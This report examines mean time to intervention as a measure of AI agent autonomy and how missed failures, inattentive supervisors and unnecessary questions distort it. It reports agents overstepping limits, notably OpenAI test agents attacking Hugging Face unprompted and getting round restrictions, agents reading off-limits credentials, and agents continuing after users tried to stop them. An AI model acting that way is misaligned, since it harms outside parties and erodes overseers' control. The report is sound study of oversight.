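A separate interval for each level of severity is usually more informative. D worked for about 11 hours between minor interventions and had one severe intervention in 100 hours, while E worked for 5 hours between minor interventions and had no severe ones. This shows the difference without requiring agreement on a weight. The severe figures are very uncertain, though, because they depend on whether a single event happened.

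Severity is also hard to judge because a successful intervention prevents the harm. If a supervisor notices the wrong database name in the agent's plan, the log may record a small correction. If she notices it just before the command runs, the log may record an emergency stop. The agent made the same mistake in both cases, but a more attentive supervisor made it look less serious. Reviewers can reduce this problem by rating what would probably have happened without the intervention, although they have to guess.

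Counting harmful events directly can reverse a ranking based on interventions. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports on 16 search missions in which teams of robots worked either with a human operator or alone. The operators stepped in, for example, to guide robots through places where the robots were prone to errors. The teams with an operator went longer between safety-related events and found more of the objects they were looking for. The robots working alone would still have ranked first by time between interventions, because they had no operator to intervene.

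## When nobody steps in because nobody noticed

An agent whose supervisor has stopped paying attention can look almost as independent as a robot with no operator. Whether an intervention was needed and whether anyone made one are separate questions, so there are four possible cases. The table shows them for an imaginary agent that runs for 100 hours.

| | Someone stepped in | Nobody stepped in |
|---|---|---|
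| Intervention needed | 12 caught failures | 18 missed failures |
| Intervention not needed | 8 unneeded interventions | Work rightly left alone |

The raw mean of 5 hours is based only on the 20 times someone stepped in. The agent needed help 30 times, or once every 3.3 hours. Missed failures lengthen the interval and unneeded interventions shorten it, so the two errors can cancel out. If a nervous supervisor had stepped in needlessly 18 times instead of 8, the mean would have been 3.3 hours, which is correct only by luck, and 18 failures would still have been missed.

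A run with a missed failure looks the same in a log as a run that went well. Both end without an intervention, so the usual calculation credits the agent with the full length of each. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents involving agents, describes how Lovable's app-building agent wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so that it admitted the people it should have blocked. Nobody caught the error before publication, and more than 170 applications went out with it.

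### How missed failures lengthen the interval

A simple model separates the agent's failures from the supervisor's attention:

rate of needed interventions made = failure rate × chance that a person notices × chance that the person then acts in time

Suppose supervisors act in time on every failure they notice and never step in unnecessarily. Agent A fails every 2 hours, and its supervisor notices 90% of the failures. Agent B fails every hour, and its supervisor notices 20%.

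| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100 hours | 50 | 100 |
| Failures noticed | 45 | 20 |
| Failures missed | 5 | 80 |
| Mean time to intervention | 2.2 hours | 5 hours |

Agent B fails twice as often as Agent A, and 16 times as many of its failures go unnoticed, yet its mean time to intervention is more than twice as long. B would rank below A only if its supervisor noticed more than 45% of its failures.

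An interval of 5 hours could come from an agent that fails every 5 hours under a supervisor who notices every failure, or from one that fails every 30 minutes under a supervisor who notices a tenth of the failures. Nobody can distinguish these agents using the log alone. Someone also has to check work that nobody interrupted, which a later section covers, and decide which interventions were needed. People often disagree about the second question.

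### Why people stop checking

People may become less likely to notice an agent's failures as it improves. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation", including that people who only supervise a machine lose the practice they need to take over when it fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research, which found that reliable automation can make people complacent, so they monitor it less.

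Unnoticed failures can make mean time to intervention greatly exaggerate an agent's progress. Suppose an agent fails every 2 hours and its supervisor notices 60% of the failures, for a mean time to intervention of 3.3 hours. A new version fails half as often, but the supervisor, who now trusts it more, notices only 30% of its failures. The mean time to intervention quadruples to 13.3 hours, while missed failures per 100 hours fall only from 20 to 17.5.

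Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people catch a coding agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the tests did not reveal. One silent defect was that the code ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

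Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 65 cases they did some checking beyond the required tests, but many of them only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, which would not necessarily have exposed the defect. They noticed the defect in 30 cases (about 42%) and fixed it in 26 of those (87%), so noticing was the main difficulty. The other two fixes came about in other ways.

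People who missed a defect were usually confident that there wasn't one. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A firm therefore can't learn much about missed failures by asking supervisors how sure they are.

An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. If the pattern is real, interventions will cluster after obvious errors, and we may learn little about the agent from a period without interventions after one success.

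The 39% is specific to these tasks. The share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. It rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check serious work more closely.

People also miss errors when they supervise web agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at the same time with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a browser. Participants could edit its plan, take over the browser and refuse irreversible actions. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result. On a question about how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 answers were wrong.

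The researchers then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. A firm that adopted such a display might save review time without reducing the number of missed failures.

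### What people approve

A permission prompt gives a person the chance to stop a harmful action before it happens, but only if they read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

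Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. If an agent proposed a dangerous command every 10 hours, that difference alone would lengthen the average time between refusals from 59 hours to 200. An analyst comparing the early and late parts of the log might wrongly conclude that the agent had become safer. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

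Anthropic used this experiment to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check in its own product, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose by approving a bad command, which may have made them less careful than developers usually are. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

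Some evidence suggests that people also miss serious errors in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the severity, and flagged sessions are not typical, so this percentage does not apply to ordinary work.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate can't show how carefully they read the prompts, because most are probably for safe commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving rather than growing trust.

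The case for widening an agent's permissions is also weaker when reviewers approve its actions without paying attention. In the earlier example, a reviewer refused none of 300 proposed file edits, which put the refusal rate below about 1%. If the reviewer catches every bad edit, the rate of bad edits is also below about 1%. But if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of them, as the testers did with dangerous commands, about 7% of edits could be bad.

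Even careful people can't judge a permission prompt that contains too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some products ask for permission without giving any context, so users have to guess. Others show the raw command, which technical users can often judge but others typically can't. A short command may also run a long script whose contents the prompt doesn't show.

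*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear (a few reports involved both). The reports include only cases where someone eventually discovered the damage, so they can't be used to estimate how often approval fails. But the failure can be missed in the logs of either kind of case, because the first contains no interventions and the second contains only an approval.

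### Whether experienced users are still watching

A person has to be involved in the work to notice a failure. Anthropic found that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If agents fail more often on complex tasks, these figures suggest that people are less involved where failures are more likely.

Both percentages are upper bounds, because the context Claude examined for each tool call can contain a person's words even when nobody is directing the agent. For example, if an agent moderates a user's message, the user who wrote it isn't supervising the agent.

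At least about 13% of calls on the simplest tasks and 33% on complex ones therefore showed no human involvement, although someone may have reviewed the results later. The 20-point gap is less certain, because Claude may have overestimated involvement more on one kind of task than on the other. Involvement also doesn't guarantee attention, since the testers who approved a dangerous command were involved too.

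Anthropic responds to the worry about inattention by noting that experienced users interrupt more turns even as they approve more actions automatically, which suggests that they are still watching. The company's later data offer some support. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they may be saving their attention for decisions that matter more. But some of those rejections will reflect a change of mind or personal taste.

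Experienced users' higher interruption rate is a good reason to doubt that they have simply stopped looking. But it doesn't show that they catch a larger share of failures, because, as Anthropic acknowledges, they may also take on harder tasks. Suppose the agent fails in 10% of new users' turns and 30% of experienced users' turns. New users, who interrupt 5% of turns, would catch at most half of the failures during the run, while experienced users, who interrupt 9%, would catch at most 30%.

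In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programming skill mattered more than practice with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. People who said they had more experience with AI agents did no better than those with less. But the experiment tested how well people review finished code, and experience with agents may help more with spotting trouble during a run.

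### Noticing too late

A supervisor can notice a failure and still be unable to prevent the harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that in 54 of 60 incidents, users had only a late opportunity to intervene or none at all. Some agents completed consequential actions faster than anyone could react. In 17 of 42 incidents, the agent's actions or their effects continued after the user tried to intervene. Something went wrong in all of these cases, so they can't show how often people act in time when agents fail.

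People can't always tell whether refusing an action worked, either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. A log would show several interventions, but not whether any of them worked. It might also record a stop made after the damage the same way as one that prevented it.

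Automated monitoring can give people more time to act. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends systems that monitor an agent as it works and either halt it or alert a person when something looks wrong. It warns that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures. Staff who get too many false alarms may start dismissing them, much as the testers approved a dangerous command after dozens of harmless ones.

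### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week after the attack's peak to discover that its agents were responsible. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

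| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees early signs of unauthorised behaviour by an agent |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation runs |
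| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |

About eight days therefore passed between the start of the attack and when OpenAI began stopping the runs. If someone had judged the agents by mean time to intervention, those eight days would have counted in the agents' favour.

The main problem in July was that nobody at OpenAI noticed. The company already used automated monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI reached that conclusion in hindsight, so the system might do less well against a failure nobody has studied.

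In May, by contrast, people noticed signs of a problem, but nobody acted on them in time. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how significant those signs were. Staff fixed the immediate problems and resumed the evaluations. A log could record their work as an intervention, even though the agents soon found new ways around the restrictions.

The incident shows that even a company with specialist security staff can miss a serious failure for days. But it happened in an internal test with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, and one incident isn't enough to tell how often supervisors miss failures elsewhere.

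For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Some of these pauses will probably be unnecessary. The pauses will shorten the mean time to intervention even if the agents behave no worse than before.

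## Why fewer interventions need not mean better work

Even if a supervisor noticed every failure, some interventions in the log would not indicate a fault. Many are answers to questions that the agent may have been right to ask. Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks than on simple ones. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and takes the higher rate as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But the company warns against overstating this, because Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and features such as Plan Mode, in which it presents a plan before making changes, may affect how often it stops.

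Usage data can't show whether an agent's questions were worth asking, because nobody knows what would have happened if the agent had guessed instead. Several experiments have tested this directly.

### Agents that ask and agents that guess

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that agents could usually do, deleted one or two details from the instructions, and ran the agents with and without a tool for asking the user. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five details in each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. In the table below, an agent succeeds if at least one of its three attempts passes.

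| Tasks and model | Has to guess | Can ask | Has full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LHAW*, tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 100% |
| *LHAW*, tool use, GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 100% |
| *LHAW*, software, GPT-5.2 | 69% | 91% | 88% |
| *LHAW*, software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 79% | 96% |
| *HiL-Bench*, database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 39% | 91% |
| *HiL-Bench*, software, Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 9% | 69% |

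The two software rows from *LHAW* show how counting questions can rank agents in the wrong order. GPT-5.2 asked almost nine times as many questions per attempt as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used the tool in only 11% of attempts. If answers count as interventions and the two agents ran for similar times, Sonnet had a much longer mean time to intervention. It was also the better guesser. But GPT-5.2 solved more tasks once it could ask. (Its 91% isn't directly comparable with its 88% under full information, because several altered tasks came from the same original.)

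The scores in *HiL-Bench* are near zero by design because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever pass by guessing. The difference between the last two columns is more informative. Agents that could ask questions still did far worse than agents with full information, mostly because they didn't notice what was missing. On database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex 14%.

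An agent often can't ask all its questions before it starts. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the task and ask questions but not look at the database, it uncovered only 11% of the gaps. Many gaps become visible only when the agent finds, for example, seven columns that could each hold a school's "rating". A question mid-run can therefore be a sign that the agent has investigated properly.

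An earlier experiment had similar results. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened 500 descriptions of software problems and found that agents required to ask questions solved up to 74% more of the problems than agents that had to guess. Without that requirement, most models almost never asked. In a test of whether models notice missing information, Qwen 3 Coder didn't ask a single question, even when told that asking was critical to success. A log of that test would make Qwen 3 Coder look like the most independent agent in the study.

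These experiments probably overstate the value of questions in ordinary work. The researchers removed information on purpose, but many real requests are complete enough to act on. The "users" were language models that had the missing information and answered immediately. Real users may be busy, get annoyed by questions, or not know the answer.

### What a question costs and what it saves

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and run for 20 hours in total. The first asks 40 questions, which take a person 2 minutes each to answer, and fails 5 tasks. The second asks no questions and fails 30 tasks. Each failure takes 30 minutes to repair.

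| | Agent that asks | Agent that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 40 × 2 = 80 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Repairing failures | 5 × 30 = 150 minutes | 30 × 30 = 900 minutes |
| Total human time | 230 minutes | 900 minutes |

The agent that asks has a mean time to intervention of 30 minutes. The agent that guesses takes almost four times as much human time, but its log contains no interventions during a run.

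Counting repairs as interventions doesn't correct the ranking. The agent that asks would then have 45 interventions, or one every 27 minutes, and the agent that guesses would have 30, or one every 40 minutes. The agent that guesses would still rank higher because a 2-minute answer counts as much as a 30-minute repair.

The result depends on how long questions and repairs take. Guessing would take less time overall if each question took more than about 19 minutes, including the time the person needs to regain concentration, or if each repair took less than about 3 minutes, as it might for a badly worded email that nobody has sent yet. With the original times, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 1 in 15 chance of preventing a failure. The comparison also assumes that someone finds all the failures, which is harder for the agent that has 30 of them.

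Many of the questions agents ask don't meet even that low standard. In *HiL-Bench*, only 54% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions about database tasks, and 26% of those about software, were about something that was missing. Pu and colleagues had a language model review the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked questions, and it judged that 38% of those attempts included unnecessary requests for clarification. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that results often level off or get worse as agents ask more questions, while the burden on the user grows.

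The number of questions an agent asks is a poor guide to its judgement, whether that number is high or low. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask when an answer would be valuable, compared several methods on a mixture of vague and complete instructions. Agents using some of these methods asked about vague instructions at similar rates but differed substantially in how well they judged whether a question was needed.

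Trinh and colleagues score agents on both kinds of error. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps it resolves by asking. Their score is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps in a task by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores 14.5% on Ask-F1. An agent that never asks resolves no gaps, so it can't score well either. Mean time to intervention also penalises the first agent, but it rewards the second. However, Ask-F1 requires a list of what was missing, which a benchmark has but a log of ordinary work usually doesn't.

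### Work that moves to after the run

An agent can also avoid interventions by leaving work for people to do after the run. In August 2025, METR reported on an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent worked alone, so there were no interventions to count, but it passed the tests written by the projects' developers in 38% of its attempts.

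METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's code changes by hand and judged that none could be merged as they stood. The four that had passed the tests would have needed an average of 26 minutes of human work to fix. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. Across all 15 changes, the average was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that had failed.

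For comparison, the original tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours. By METR's estimates, a change that passed the tests still left about a third of the human work to do, though someone who looked only at the log would have thought none remained.

The estimates are very rough. METR's reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and they estimated the repair times instead of making the repairs. Both projects have unusually strict standards, so the same code might have been acceptable elsewhere. The agent was basic and its model is now old, so code from current agents may need much less repair.

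More recent work suggests that people can deal with some of these problems during the session. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests coding agents with a simulated user who starts with incomplete instructions, reveals more requirements over time, inspects the code and asks for revisions. Revision led the strongest models to write cleaner code, but they solved only about half as many tasks as they did with complete instructions from the start. Many of the user's messages contain new information, so a short interval between them isn't evidence that the agent keeps making mistakes.

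In other cases, nothing prompts a person to recheck the agent's work. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five recent models in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and the information it sees. They made the goal, background information or rules of each task ambiguous or missing. When the rules were ambiguous or missing, the task completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that complied with the intended rules fell by 73 points.

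In one task, an agent can set every access permission on a directory correctly and still fail the compliance check because it read a credentials file that was off limits. The violation isn't visible in the finished work, and no later repair can undo it. The drop of 73 points includes violations of rules that the agents had not been told, so it is partly due to incomplete instructions. But users do forget to mention rules, and an agent that carries on without checking will have a longer interval between interventions than one that checks.

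The agents in *AM-Bench* received no replies when they asked for clarification, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing each run in which an agent asked with the same agent's results under full instructions. By this estimate, answers could rescue much of the unfinished work but would leave most rule violations in place. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists. The rate of questions also varied more between harnesses (the software around a model) than between models, so a firm could change its agent's mean time to intervention by changing the harness and keeping the same model.

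### Interventions that make the result worse

Interventions can also do damage. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated critic, a small language model that watched an agent and stepped in when it predicted failure. In one version, the critic undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. In the other, it let the action stand and added a warning.

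The critic was good at predicting failure, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. Given one random step from a failed run and one from a successful run, it would rate the step from the failed run as more likely to fail about 94% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect critic would score 1.

But the critic cut the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38% on a set of questions that require combining several facts. Every version of the critic lowered this model's success rate by at least 25 percentage points. Two other models lost between zero and about 7 points.

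AUROC measures how well the critic separates failing runs from succeeding ones, but not what happens after it steps in. That depends on how many failing runs the intervention rescues and how many succeeding runs it disrupts:

change in success rate = failure rate × share of failures rescued − success rate × share of successes disrupted

In a pilot study with simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time. Interventions rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed and disrupted about 56% of those that would have succeeded. The formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. Interventions helped overall, despite the higher disruption rate, because few runs would have succeeded without them. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version of the critic raised this agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

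At the same rates, intervening would hurt a better agent. If the agent failed only 36% of the time, the change would be 0.36 × 0.12 − 0.64 × 0.56 = −0.32, a loss of 32 points. At these rates, intervening helps only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 82% of the time. Both rates are rough, because agents often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next even without intervention.

Better prediction would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that a critic that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success on the multi-fact questions by 4 to 8 points. A critic that can predict a failure may still not know how to correct it. For one model, success fell from 57% to 51% with the critic, and to 49% with equally frequent interventions that ignored the critic's predictions. Most of the damage came in the first two steps, when the critic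 interrupted agents that already had the right answer.

People may do better than this critic. A person can tell the agent what is wrong or supply a missing fact, whereas the critic could only undo an action or give a general warning. Human operators improved the results of the search robots described earlier. MiniMax-M2.1 did even worse when the researchers replaced the general warning with a more specific explanation, but the agent's own model wrote that explanation, so it contained no outside knowledge. The experiment is therefore better evidence about interrupting an agent without giving it much new information than about human supervision.

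Nervous supervisors do sometimes interrupt in that way. If they learned to wait, the mean time to intervention would rise and the work might improve, but any improvement would come from the supervisors.

### When the interval becomes a target

Rewarding staff or developers for a longer interval gives them a reason to lengthen it in whatever way is easiest. Under what economists call Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in it. At least one company has used the interval as a target. Gitpod said in 2025 that it judged its own product by how far it extended the interval, though that doesn't show that the target did any harm.

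The best evidence on the effect of pressure comes from an experiment by Pu and colleagues. They added a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions and measured how much being able to ask questions increased its progress on tasks with missing information. Nobody in the experiment was trying to improve a metric.

| What the note told the agent about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Increase in progress from asking |
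|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

When a note told the agent that the user was very busy, it asked a third fewer questions than it did without a note. Over the same running time, the average interval between questions would have grown by half, but the agent lost more than a quarter of the benefit of asking. A firm could add such a note in a minute and make its agent appear more autonomous.

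The table also shows that some pressure to ask fewer questions can be reasonable. The agent lost only 2.3 points when it went from 266 questions to 186, but 6.6 when it went from 186 to 124. It seems to have dropped its least useful questions first. But a firm can't tell from the interval alone when the agent has started to drop useful ones.

Training could have a stronger effect than instructions. If a developer rewarded an agent only for a long interval, its best strategy would be never to ask, so we would expect it to stop asking. Trinh and colleagues guarded against a version of this when they trained a model to ask better questions. They rewarded it 0.3 for each relevant question, penalized it 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found.

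Managers could also reach a target by giving the agent easier work. In the earlier task-mix example, the agent that spent 20% of its time on easy work had a mean time to intervention of 4.9 hours. Raising that share to 80% would increase the mean to 14.3 hours, but the agent would be no better, and people would have to do the hard work.

The most dangerous way to raise the mean time to intervention would be to discourage supervisors from stepping in. Suppose a supervisor corrects 10 real errors in 100 hours, taking 2 minutes each time. Her manager asks for a longer interval, so she lets half of the errors pass. The mean time to intervention doubles from 10 hours to 20, and she saves 10 minutes. If each uncorrected error later takes 30 minutes to repair, the firm spends 150 minutes on repairs, and some errors may reach customers before anyone fixes them.

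These last two responses are predictions based on incentives, and neither example shows how common they are. California's disengagement reports created a similar incentive, but that doesn't prove companies acted on it. A target might also prompt useful changes, such as writing clearer instructions, granting access before the run starts, or fixing an unreliable test that keeps stopping the agent. These changes lengthen the interval and save people time.

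Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent has improved. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked only about what it couldn't find there. It averaged 4 questions per problem and obtained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder did with 6.

Agents have plenty of room to improve in this way. About three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.6's questions on the *HiL-Bench* software tasks were irrelevant. If it asked only the relevant ones, the interval between questions would almost quadruple without making the work worse. Training can help agents do this. The model that Trinh and colleagues trained asked a larger share of relevant questions, found more of the gaps and completed more tasks.

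Agents that make fewer mistakes need fewer corrections, which is probably part of why Anthropic's staff intervened less per session in late 2025, as Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

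## What to report beside the figure

Mean time to intervention is useful only if readers can tell what it implies for their decision. Someone choosing between two agents needs different information alongside the number than someone planning a rota or deciding whether to stop requiring approvals.

| What to report | Details | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of intervention | The acts counted, with a separate rate for each class | How much staff time to set aside, or how far to trust the agent |
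| Clock | Whether waits, idle time and parallel subagents count | How many agents to give each supervisor |
| Count and confidence interval | Number of interventions, total time and the range for the true mean | Whether a difference between two agents is worth acting on |
| Task mix | Hours and interventions for each kind of work | Whether the figure applies to the buyer's own workload |
| Supervision in force | Approval settings, automated monitors, and who was watching | Whether to relax supervision |
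| Results | Share of work accepted, and share later found to be wrong | Whether to use the agent at all |
| Severity of errors | Number at each level, including missed failures | Which actions should need approval |

*AIPC* (2026), which describes agents that deploy AI models with Qualcomm's software, is unusually specific about what its reported times include. They cover the time the agent spends thinking, writing code and waiting for commands, but not the time to download model weights. The paper's definition of an intervention is less clear. One passage defines it as a point where a person has to correct something, but another also counts the agent reporting success and asking for confirmation, which may need no correction. Each result comes from a single run, so readers can't tell how much the number of interventions would vary between runs.

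A report should give the number of interventions and the operating time separately, because their ratio can hide a change in both. In a live test of *Wink*, a system that guides coding agents back on course, engineers intervened 4.2% less per session than in the control group. The agent also ran for 4.3% less time per session, though that difference was not statistically significant. Mean time to intervention was therefore 0.957/0.958, or 99.9%, of what it was in the control group, and someone who saw only the mean would conclude that the system had made no difference.

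If the developer publishes the hours and interventions for each kind of work, buyers can reweight the figure to match their own mix of tasks. Analysts can estimate a survival curve if the developer also publishes how long each run lasted and how it ended.

A report should describe how well the supervision worked as well as its settings. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how good their interventions are, how much time and mental effort they put in, and whether the system recovers. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Pan and colleagues found that 68% of 86 deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before an intervention, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. So in many deployments, inattentive staff could both lengthen the time to intervention and make the results look better than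 they are.

Results need their own line because greater autonomy doesn't reliably improve them. Trumpler and colleagues ran 240 simulations of a supply chain in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another. The study's autonomy score rises when an agent creates more of its own tasks and consults a person about fewer of them. Higher scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, but had no clear relationship with costs for the other two. The simulated user approved every request, so these results can't show how much good advice would have helped.

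To assess severity, Partnership on AI suggests considering an action's stakes and whether it can be reversed. Transferring money, deleting records and sending messages are hard to undo, while mistakes in a test environment usually aren't. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports include recurring failures, the frequency and severity of errors, and how long the agent took to return to a safe state. It also recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before testing starts, so nobody can choose the standard after seeing the scores.

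### Auditing the runs nobody interrupted

To estimate missed failures, a team has to check work that nobody interrupted. Suppose an agent operates for 1,000 hours and people intervene 50 times, so the raw figure is 20 hours. Reviewers decide that 40 of the interventions were needed. They also check a random 100 of the 900 runs that ended without an intervention. They find a missed failure in 6, which suggests about 54 among all 900.

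| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needed interventions that people made | – | 40 |
| Estimated runs with a missed failure | 900 × 6/100 | 54 |
| Needed interventions in total | 40 + 54 | 94 |
| Mean time to needed intervention | 1,000 / 94 | 10.6 hours |

The agent needed help almost twice as often as its supervisors intervened, and they caught only about 43% of its failures. Removing the 10 unneeded interventions without the audit would have made the estimate worse by raising it to 25 hours (1,000/40).

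The calculation assumes that each run with a missed failure needed one intervention. If each needed two, the mean would be 6.8 hours. The calculation also leaves out failures that people missed in runs where they stepped in for another reason, so the reviewers should sample those runs too.

A sample of 100 runs with six missed failures is small. The exact binomial method gives a 95% interval of 2.2% to 12.6% for the share of runs with a missed failure, or about 20 to 113 runs out of 900. The mean time to needed intervention could therefore be anywhere from about 6.5 to 16.6 hours. Even the top of this range is below the raw figure of 20 hours. If a check of 400 runs found 24 missed failures, the range would narrow to about 8 to 13 hours.

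Even if the reviewers had found no failures in the 100 runs, up to about 3% of all the runs could still contain one. At 3%, there would be 27 missed failures and the mean would be about 15 hours.

These ranges account for chance in which runs the reviewers sampled, but not for the reviewers' mistakes. If they found only 60% of the failures in their sample, the sample contained 10, which implies 90 overall and a mean of 7.7 hours. If instead they missed none but two of the six they found were false alarms, the mean would be 13.2 hours.

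Auditors can work hard and still miss failures. Many participants did so in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, and some misread the evidence they had gathered. It helps to specify the check in advance, such as comparing an agent's payments with the bank's records. A firm can also plant known errors in some runs to measure how many its auditors find, though real errors may be harder to spot.

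Deciding that 40 of the 50 interventions were needed also takes judgement. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) proposes randomly choosing whether to intervene at the points in a run where it is possible, then comparing the outcomes. This measures the average effect of intervening, but it can't show whether a particular intervention was needed. It also requires leaving some problems alone on purpose, so it is best suited to test environments. In the example, the audit matters more than this judgement. If only 30 interventions had been needed, the mean would rise from 10.6 hours to 11.9.

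### Completion within a set number of interventions

Another approach is to count interventions only alongside completed work. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define two measures of this kind. The "human-in-the-loop load" is the total number of interventions on tasks that the agent completed successfully. The other measure is the completion rate within at most k interventions:

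TCR@k = tasks completed with k or fewer interventions / tasks attempted

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and completes eight, which need 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 interventions. Its load is 10 interventions. It completes 30% of tasks with no interventions, 50% with at most one, 70% with at most two, and 80% with no limit. A manager whose staff can handle only one intervention per task can expect half the tasks to be completed.

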